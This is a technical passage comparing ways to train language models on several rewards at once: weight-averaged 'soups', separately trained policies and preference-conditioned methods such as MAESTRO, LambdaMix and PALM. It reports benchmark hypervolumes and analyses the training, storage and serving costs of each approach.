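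Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, let training set the distribution. Their argument is that an average can hide a neglected group. If a change to the policy raises the weighted score by 0.1 for 90% of weightings and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest, the average still rises by 0.08. Their method, MAESTRO, starts with all weightings equally likely. Before each policy update, it generates answers for a few random weightings and estimates how the average weighted score would change if each parameter $c_i$ of the Dirichlet distribution grew. With $g_i$ as that estimate and $\eta$ as a step size, it sets

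$$c_i\leftarrow c_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}.$$

This makes the weightings that the policy serves badly more frequent. PPO then trains the policy on weightings from the new distribution.

The study includes rewarded soups. It repeats every run with five random seeds, which is rare in these comparisons. All methods started from LLaMA-2-7B. Two of the other methods in the table are also single models. *Panacea* builds the weighting into the LoRA layers and trains under a fixed distribution of weightings, while *Rewards-in-Context* learns by imitation to produce answers that match the reward scores stated in the prompt. Higher hypervolume is better, and numbers are comparable only within a column.

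| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Bone soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

For the harmless and helpful pair, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.22 for MAESTRO and 0.08 for the soups, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 1.8. Lee and colleagues also rescored all the answers with reward models that no method had trained on, and MAESTRO still scored higher.

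Yet the ordinary soups beat Panacea on all three pairs and Rewards-in-Context on two, so a single conditioned model is not always better than a soup. The results also depend on the set-up. When Lee and colleagues trained MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA, its scores stayed close together across all weightings, even after extra passes through the data. They suspect that the original study avoided this because it used a larger model and full fine-tuning. The scores of their version of bone soups also bunched together at $b=0.6$, the value the original study usually chose, and the table uses 0.7.

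For some pairs of rewards, any method can gain only a little. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked two answers in the same order. The rankings matched on 26% of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, a strong conflict, but on about 44% for the summary rewards, close to the 50% expected for unrelated rewards. For one pair of summary rewards, even separately trained policies barely differed.

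### LambdaMix

Karouzos and Aletras's November 2026 study allows the most detailed comparison, because it tests soups, separately trained policies and conditioned policies on the same prompts. Their own conditioned policy, *LambdaMix*, has one LoRA adapter per reward and mixes them in the proportions μ, exactly as a soup does. The difference lies in the training. Each update works as follows:

1. Choose a weighting μ and mix the adapters in those proportions.
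2. Generate eight responses to each prompt with the mixed model.
3. Score every response on every reward, and standardise the eight scores for each reward separately, in the way GRPO does.
4. Add up the standardised scores with the weights μ, then standardise these sums over the whole batch.
5. Make responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely, under a KL penalty.

Suppose a response is two standard deviations above the group's mean for helpfulness and one below it for harmlessness. With weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, its combined score is 1.25, so training makes it more likely. With the weights reversed, the score is −0.25 and training makes it less likely. In both cases the update changes both adapters, so the helpfulness adapter also learns from harmlessness scores, unlike the helpfulness expert in a soup.

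LambdaMix trains on fewer weightings than its description might suggest. It cycles through four: all the weight on helpfulness, all on harmlessness, equal weights, and one random draw. To start training gently, it pulls every weighting towards equal weights at first, then lets it move away from them. In the two extreme weightings, the larger weight passes 0.99 within the first 50 of 500 updates. From then on, about half the updates train a single adapter on practically a single reward, and a quarter train it on the equal mixture. The random draw also shifts towards one reward, so a draw of (0.7, 0.3) would end near (0.94, 0.06).

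LambdaMix therefore trains little or not at all on most of the eleven weightings in the tests. Between the weightings it trains on, it interpolates as a soup does. The method resembles the remedy of adding a middle policy, except that the same two adapters have to work both alone and together.

### Soups against separately trained policies

Karouzos and Aletras used three tasks, each with two rewards. In the assistant task, they scored responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The mathematics task has 300 school problems, each with two added instructions, such as "Use at most 40 words in your response," and they scored responses for correct answers and for following the instructions. The rewriting task has 111 comments, and they scored each rewrite for how much of the original wording it kept and for privacy. They ran this task only on the two larger models.

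They trained two sets of separate policies, or *specialists*, each with one policy at each of five weightings (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). One set used ordinary GRPO, which standardises the weighted sum of the rewards. The other used the variant GDPO, which standardises each reward first, as LambdaMix does. The table gives hypervolumes, and higher is better. The last column is LambdaMix without separate standardisation of the rewards.

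| Task and model | Soup | GDPO specialists | GRPO specialists | Prompted policy | LambdaMix | LambdaMix, rewards not standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, Olmo 3 7B | 0.624 | 0.463 | 0.471 | 0.440 | 0.763 | 0.703 |
| Assistant, Qwen3-4B | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.791 | 0.768 |
| Assistant, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.740 | 0.776 | 0.874 | 0.848 |
| Assistant, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.855 | 0.827 |
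| Mathematics, Olmo 3 7B | 0.414 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.404 | 0.529 | 0.514 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.656 | 0.737 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.522 | 0.810 | 0.759 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.796 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.572 | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.426 | 0.332 | 0.386 | 0.438 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.353 | 0.446 | 0.455 |

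The GDPO column is the best match for the soups, because Karouzos and Aletras made each soup from the GDPO experts for the two single rewards. The soups and the specialists should therefore have the same two endpoints and differ only in the trade-offs between them.

Three rows don't fit that description. For the assistant task on Olmo, helpfulness changed by 2.95 between the soup's two ends, yet all five GDPO specialists scored within 0.53 of each other. These results can't both be right if the soup's ends are two of those specialists. The rewriting results have smaller mismatches of the same kind for both models. The soup's largest win in the table, on Olmo, and its largest loss, on rewriting with the 27B model, are therefore both unreliable.

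The results in the other seven rows are close. On the assistant task, the soups were within 0.004 of the GDPO specialists on all three Qwen models. In mathematics, they matched the specialists on Qwen3-4B and were slightly ahead on Qwen3.5-9B. They were about 0.035 behind on Olmo and the 27B model, where they still achieved about 90% of the specialists' improvement over the starting model.

Hypervolume favors the soups here, since each had eleven settings and each set of specialists had only five policies. Karouzos and Aletras also report the average weighted score when each weighting gets the model meant for it, which extra settings don't automatically raise. On that measure, the GDPO specialists led in all seven rows, by 0.002 to 0.039. The measure slightly favors the specialists, because the two extreme weightings make up two fifths of their average but only two elevenths of the soups',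 and extreme weightings usually get higher weighted scores. That alone could explain the smallest leads, but not the lead of 0.039, in mathematics on the 27B model.

Training a policy on a compromise between the rewards seems to produce a somewhat better one than averaging the experts' weights, but the difference is small on most of these tasks. Rame and colleagues found much the same in 2023, with older models. The new study has no repeated runs either, so it can't establish differences of a few thousandths.

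### Soups against conditioned policies

The soup's hypervolume was higher than the prompted policy's in seven of the ten rows, all except the three for Qwen models on the assistant task. The soup also beat Panacea and two other conditioned methods, each in at least nine rows. Karouzos and Aletras adapted all these methods to their own training set-up. Conditioned policies are sensitive to the choice of training weightings, so better tuning might have improved their results.

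LambdaMix beat the soup in nine of the ten rows, and in all ten without separate standardisation. On the assistant task with the two larger Qwen models, at least one LambdaMix setting dominated every setting of every rival method, which is a stronger result than a higher hypervolume.

It also gave users more control. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving from one end of its range of settings to the other changed helpfulness by 1.93 and harmlessness by 1.98, versus 0.51 and 0.73 for the soup. Ten of its eleven settings were non-dominated, compared with six for the soup. The prompted policy moved helpfulness by only 0.30.

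On the 27B model, the soup's accuracy in mathematics varied by 75 percentage points across the settings, compared with 48 for LambdaMix. The soup's range was wider mainly because its accuracy fell further as compliance rose. With all the weight on compliance, LambdaMix still solved 47% of the problems and followed 98% of the instructions.

### How much of the lead comes from varied weightings

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's equal setting scored higher than the GDPO specialist for equal weights, even though the specialist had trained on exactly that compromise with as many responses. LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for the specialist. Its equal setting was also more helpful than the specialists trained on helpfulness alone.

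This result implies that the specialists fell well short of the rewards they could have reached, and that the experts in the soups did too. A better way of trading one reward for the other can't explain it, because no compromise should be more helpful than an expert that has fully maximised helpfulness, apart from small effects of the KL penalty.

Karouzos and Aletras ran control experiments on Qwen3.5-9B that help find the cause. They kept LambdaMix's two adapters, starting values and amount of training, but fixed the mixture, the reward weights or both at equal proportions. The table gives the hypervolumes, with the soups for comparison.

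| Training | Assistant | Mathematics | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix, both vary together | 0.874 | 0.810 | 0.386 |
| Only the mixture varies | 0.814 | 0.662 | 0.324 |
| Only the reward weights vary | 0.796 | 0.632 | 0.324 |
| Both fixed | 0.820 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary soup | 0.743 | 0.685 | 0.419 |

On the assistant task, the version with both weightings fixed is scalarised MORL at one weighting, with two adapters instead of one. It scored 0.820, compared with 0.776 for the prompted policy, the best rival method. LambdaMix therefore keeps about 45% of its lead over the prompted policy when the weightings don't vary.

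For a customer who wants an equal balance, the fixed version was better than LambdaMix. Its eleven settings hardly differed, so even the weakest must cover an area of at least 0.80 by itself. LambdaMix's equal setting covers 0.79, and the equal-weight GDPO specialist covers 0.73. This agrees with the two-parameter example, where joint training does slightly worse at any one weighting than a policy made for that weighting. Varied weightings added range, whereas the fixed version's helpfulness changed by only 0.12 across its settings.

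The set-up must explain why the fixed version did so much better than the specialist with the same goal. The fixed version had twice as many trainable parameters, but the starting values may matter more. LambdaMix draws the entries of each matrix $A$ from between −0.35 and 0.35, while the default in PEFT, the software library that Karouzos and Aletras used, is about ±0.016 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Since $B$ starts at zero and the model's weights change by the product $BA$, the same step in $B$ changes the weights much more when $A$ is large. If the specialists used the default, their weights may have changed too little in 500 updates.

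The task arithmetic results fit this explanation. On Qwen3.5-9B, one combination beat or matched the other 24 on both rewards, and its hypervolume alone was higher than that of all eleven soups together. Its coefficients can't have summed to 1, or it would have been a soup. If they summed to more than 1, the experts had stopped training too early.

So the lead of 0.13 over the soup on this task does not fairly measure what averaging loses. A better test, which Karouzos and Aletras did not run, would train two single-reward experts with LambdaMix's starting values and number of parameters, average them, and compare that soup with LambdaMix.

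In mathematics, by contrast, the controls that varied only the mixture or only the reward weights had hypervolumes of 0.662 or less, below the ordinary soup's 0.685. The set-up alone therefore gave no advantage over a soup, and LambdaMix's lead depended on varying both together. This is probably because accuracy and compliance conflict more sharply in mathematics, so a method that produces only a narrow range of trade-offs covers little area. Accuracy changed by at most 0.05 across the settings of either control, compared with 0.29 for LambdaMix and 0.26 for the soup.

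### Where joint training did not win

On Olmo 3 7B, a *hierarchical mixture of experts* did best. It freezes two separately trained single-reward adapters and a merged version of them, then trains a small router to combine all three. Its hypervolume was 0.784 on the assistant task and 0.558 in mathematics, compared with 0.763 and 0.529 for LambdaMix and 0.624 and 0.414 for the ordinary soups. Training only the router therefore recovered much of what the soups lacked on this model. On the Qwen models, the router gained far less over the soup and never reached LambdaMix on these two tasks.

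Rewriting is the other exception. On Qwen3.5-9B, the soup scored 0.419 and standard LambdaMix scored 0.386. LambdaMix overtook the soup only without separate standardisation, at 0.438, and the soup remained competitive at some balances. That 0.019 lead is also small. With 111 test comments, one comment changes the privacy score by 0.009, so the judge's verdicts on about two comments could account for it.

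Standardising each reward helped all four models on the assistant task and two of the four in mathematics, but hurt both models in rewriting. A likely reason is that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If eight rewrites keep almost the same share of the original wording, standardising makes those trivial differences count as much as real differences in privacy. Standardising is useful on the assistant task because the reward models there have arbitrary scales. A developer comparing a soup with a jointly trained policy should therefore try LambdaMix with and without standardisation, and should train the soup's experts with the same care.

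## What a soup costs to train, store and serve

If a jointly trained policy usually gives better trade-offs, a developer needs another reason to choose a soup, and the usual one is to save computing resources. The simplest measure is the number of training runs. For two rewards weighted in steps of 0.1, a soup takes 2 runs, scalarised MORL takes 11 and a preference-conditioned policy takes 1.

Training runs can differ in length, since a conditioned policy may have to train for longer to learn many weightings. The runs also take a lot of compute. Rame and colleagues list a budget of 4,000 GPU-hours for their experiments with LLaMA-7b, a small model by current standards.

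### How many separate policies match a two-run soup

Nobody needs eleven MORL policies if three serve customers just as well. To find out how many it takes, Rame and colleagues computed how far a soup's expected utility exceeds that of $M$ separately trained policies, with every weight $\mu$ on the second reward equally likely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\lambda}R_\mu(\theta_\lambda)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\max_{m\in S}R_\mu\big(\theta^{*}(m)\big)\Big].$$

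$R_\mu$ is the customer's weighted reward. The first term uses the best of eleven soups for that customer, all made from the same two experts. The second uses the best of $M$ MORL policies, where $S$ is a random set of $M$ weightings, drawn from those for which the researchers had trained policies. The policies matched the soup only when $M$ was well above 2.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to MORL, because a developer with a budget for two policies would not pick their weightings at random. In the simplest quadratic model, with policies trained at weightings of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a random pair gives customers an average reward of 0.766, while the best pair, 0.25 and 0.75, gives 0.813.

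The number also depends on how well the soup performs at intermediate values of λ. The table uses the two-parameter example again and gives the average customer's reward, with the best λ for the soup and the best choice of weightings for the separate policies.

| Curvature ratio | Soup, two runs | One policy | Two policies | Three policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
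| 2 | 0.833 | 0.778 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.930 |

With a ratio of 1, the soup is exactly optimal and $M$ separate policies fall short of it by $1/(12M^2)$. With a ratio of 2, three separate policies do better than the soup. With a ratio of 10, a single policy trained on equal weights does better with half the training. So a developer who suspects a weak middle shouldn't assume that the soup takes fewer resources.

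### A training budget from 2026

Karouzos and Aletras give the costs for Qwen3.5-9B, with two rewards and LoRA adapters throughout. A *completion* is one response the model generates during training.

| Method | Runs | Completions | Stored adapter parameters | Weightings served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted policy | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
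| Soup or other merge | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Hierarchical mixture of experts | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Separate policies | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

The soup therefore requires less training than scalarised MORL, with 60% fewer completions here, but twice as much as a conditioned policy. LambdaMix scored better than the soup on most tasks with half as many completions. A comparison using equal numbers of completions would have trained LambdaMix for twice as long or given each expert only 16,000 completions.

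Training also requires scoring the generated responses. LambdaMix scores each response on both rewards, for a total of 64,000 scores. Each expert in a soup needs only its own reward, so two experts also need 64,000 scores in total. A reward model processes a finished response in one pass, while the policy needs a pass for every token it generates, so generating the responses probably takes more compute than scoring them.

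Karouzos and Aletras measure training in completions, not hours. They also leave settings with more than two rewards to future work, so it is unclear how much more training LambdaMix would need with five. If it needed 32,000 completions per reward, it would take as many completions to train as a soup.

The five separate policies include the two experts. A developer who has already trained all five can make a soup from the two experts without further training, and use it for reward weightings that fall between the five already trained.

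### Is the prompted model's cost exponential?

Jang and colleagues claim a much larger saving. They write that training grows as $O(n)$ for personalised soups and as $O(2^n)$ for the prompted alternative, where $n$ is the total number of preferences. The exponent should instead be the number of opposed pairs, because their six preferences form three such pairs and so give $2^3=8$ combinations, not $2^6=64$. The number of combinations would still grow exponentially, but the prompted model learned all eight in one training run.

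Each policy in the experiment was limited to one pass through the same 10,000 training prompts, so the soups' six policies took six passes and the two styles added later took two more. If a pass means one answer per prompt, that is 80,000 answers. Training the prompted model once and then retraining it for 16 combinations would take 20,000. If the model had to answer every prompt under every combination, the first training run would take 80,000 answers and the second 160,000. The claimed saving depends on whether the model has to be trained on every combination, and Jang and colleagues did not test this by leaving some out.

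There is reason to doubt that it does. If each training prompt combines one preference from each opposed pair at random, a phrase such as "concise and to the point" appears in half the prompts, however many pairs there are. Adding pairs makes specific combinations rarer but doesn't reduce the model's practice with each preference. LambdaMix also worked at weightings it had hardly trained on, though with only two rewards.

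The exponential count applies to scalarised MORL with a separate policy for each combination, and also to testing. Each combination is a different average of the experts, so a developer who wants to check every combination before offering it must test as many soups as prompts.

The soups also used a separate reward model for each preference, so adding a preference meant training both a reward model and a policy. The prompted version used one reward model for all preferences, because Jang and colleagues found that this worked better.

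### Whether the full front needs infinitely many runs

MORL doesn't need a separate run for every weighting to meet customers' needs, because a policy trained for one weighting is often nearly the best for similar ones. Revealing the whole front exactly would take an infinite number of runs, as Rame and colleagues write, since there are infinitely many weightings.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method for choosing a small portfolio of policies in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*. In the invented example from the first section, the helpfulness expert scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the harmlessness expert scores 0.4 and 0.9, and a policy trained on equal weights scores 0.75 on both. We assume that each policy is the best possible for its own weighting. If a new customer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness a weight of 0.25, the helpfulness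 expert and the equal-weight policy both have a weighted score of 0.75.

Even without a fourth run, the three policies serve everyone to within 10% of the best possible score. Any policy's weighted score changes along a straight line as the weighting changes. No policy can score above 0.9 when only helpfulness counts, or above 0.75 at equal weights, so halfway between those weightings no policy can score above the average of the two limits, 0.825. The customer already gets 91% of that limit, and the same calculation gives at least 91% at every other weighting.

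The method, PALM, applies this reasoning systematically:

1. Lay out a grid of weightings. Small weights get finer steps, because raising a weight from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles it, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 changes little.
2. Find a weighting that the existing policies can't be shown to serve well, train a policy for it, and repeat until none is left.
3. Drop policies that the others make unnecessary.

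Let $J_\mu(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s weighted reward minus any penalty for moving away from the starting model. For every weighting, the finished portfolio contains a policy with

$$J_\mu(\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\max_{\pi'}J_\mu(\pi')-\delta.$$

The developer sets two tolerances, $a$ and $b$, which limit $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In particular, $\varepsilon$ is at most $2a$. The number of policies is then at most

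$$N\Big(2+\frac{6}{a}\log\frac{1}{b}\Big)^{N-1}.$$

The guarantee is relative to what the training procedure can reach, and any shortfall in training adds to the error. The size limit is also very loose. With two rewards, $a=0.05$ and $b=0.01$, it allows about 1,100 policies, and with three rewards over 900,000. The portfolios that Kim and colleagues actually built were tiny:

| Task | Rewards | Weightings in the grid | Policies computed | Policies kept |
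|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| General answers | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

For mathematics and general answers, each computed policy required a fine-tuning run on a 3-billion-parameter model. For the other two tasks, the researchers combined the predictions of existing experts, so a new weighting needed no training.

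A handful of policies can nearly cover the front, but finding them takes more training runs than the number of policies kept. A soup would need two runs in mathematics instead of 6 to 13, and four for general answers instead of 11 or 12. Kim and colleagues found that their portfolios generally did better on the weighting they served worst than evenly spaced portfolios of the same final size, but the evenly spaced portfolios had used only one run per policy kept. A developer who pays for twelve runs could also keep all twelve policies.

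Portfolios can also reduce the time a soup's developer spends on testing. People have to read a model's answers and try to provoke harmful ones, and nobody can do that for every λ. PALM works with any method of producing a policy for a given reward weighting, including weight averaging, so a developer could use it to pick a few soups as presets and test those thoroughly. Evenly spaced presets can be redundant. In one safety example, the answer at equal weights was nearly identical to the answer with all the weight on safety, while PALM's choice of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave a distinct answer.

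### The cost of choosing λ

A soup's developer also has to generate validation answers. Karouzos and Aletras used 64,000 completions to train two experts. Testing a full grid of mixing weights in steps of 0.1, with 200 prompts per setting, would add about 3% to that total. With the same number of training completions per expert, the grid would add 14% for three rewards. For five, it would require more completions than the 160,000 needed to train the experts.

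Validation takes less compute per answer than training because it doesn't update any weights, but testing a full grid of soups is no longer a trivial addition somewhere between three and five rewards. Testing 100 random settings instead would take 20,000 answers. MORL and conditioned policies also need validation, so soups add compute here only to the extent that the developer tests more settings than they would for those methods.

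### Storing the experts

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, object that a soup requires storing one language model per reward and computing a new average whenever a user asks for a new weighting. They prefer a single model that takes the weighting as part of its prompt, and trained one from Mistral-7B to balance helpfulness against length.

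Fully fine-tuned experts do take a lot of storage. At two bytes per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB, so five experts take 90 GB. Averaging them means reading all 90 GB and writing another 18 GB.

LoRA mostly removes the objection. Each adapter for Qwen3.5-9B takes about 13 MB, so the original model and two adapters need only 0.15% more space than the model alone. But LoRA also makes the soup's storage advantage over separate policies negligible. Five separate policies need 66 MB of adapters and the soup's two need 26 MB, while the original model takes 18 GB.

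### Merging once or mixing for each request

With adapters, the developer can serve a soup in two ways. One is to add the adapters' weighted average to the original weights before serving, so the adapters cause no delay. Karouzos and Aletras note that the same is possible for LambdaMix when the weighting is fixed. However, each λ in use at the same time needs its own 18 GB copy of the model in memory, so serving both the pharmacist and the school takes 36 GB.

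The other way is to keep one copy of the original model and apply the adapters separately. For an input $x$ to one layer, the model computes

$$W(\lambda)x=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_i\lambda_i\,B_i(A_ix).$$

This gives the same result as merging, apart from rounding. Only the numbers $\lambda_i$ differ between customers, so the model can process the pharmacist's and the school's requests together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, two rank-8 adapters add less than 1% to the number of multiplications. The added delay may be proportionally larger, since hardware handles many small multiplications less efficiently than one big one.

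Merging suits a few fixed settings with heavy traffic, such as one soup for a whole school system, while mixing suits an application where every user has a slider. Mixing fully fine-tuned experts takes a lot of compute, because applying them separately requires a full-size multiplication for each expert. A prompted policy needs neither merging nor mixing, because every user shares the same weights.

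### Training in parallel and adding rewards later

The experts train independently, so $N$ groups of machines can train them at once, and the soup is ready when the slowest run finishes. Under the budget above, a developer with enough hardware would wait about as long for two experts as for one conditioned policy. Rame and colleagues also point out that owners of private data could each train an expert and share only its weights. The separate runs of scalarised MORL have the same advantages. Iterative soups don't, because their copies have to be merged repeatedly during training.

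The soup's modularity is clearest when a developer adds a reward. If the school later wants answers at a suitable reading level, the developer trains one more expert from the same starting model and keeps the existing experts unchanged, though the new soups still need testing. Replacing a faulty reward also takes one training run, and dropping a reward takes none.

Whether a soup saves compute depends on how long a conditioned policy has to train on all the rewards jointly. Suppose a developer starts with two rewards and adds four more, one at a time. The soup takes six runs, one expert per reward. A conditioned policy retrained from scratch after each addition takes five, so the soup saves nothing if every run is the same length. If the joint run has to grow in proportion to the number of rewards, those five runs take as much compute as $2+3+4+5+6=20$ expert runs, compared with six for the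 soup.

The saving also lasts only as long as the developer keeps the same starting model, because switching to a new one means retraining every expert. It applies to plain soups but not to bone soups, because each ingredient of a bone soup trains on a mixture of all the rewards and has to be retrained when a reward is added.
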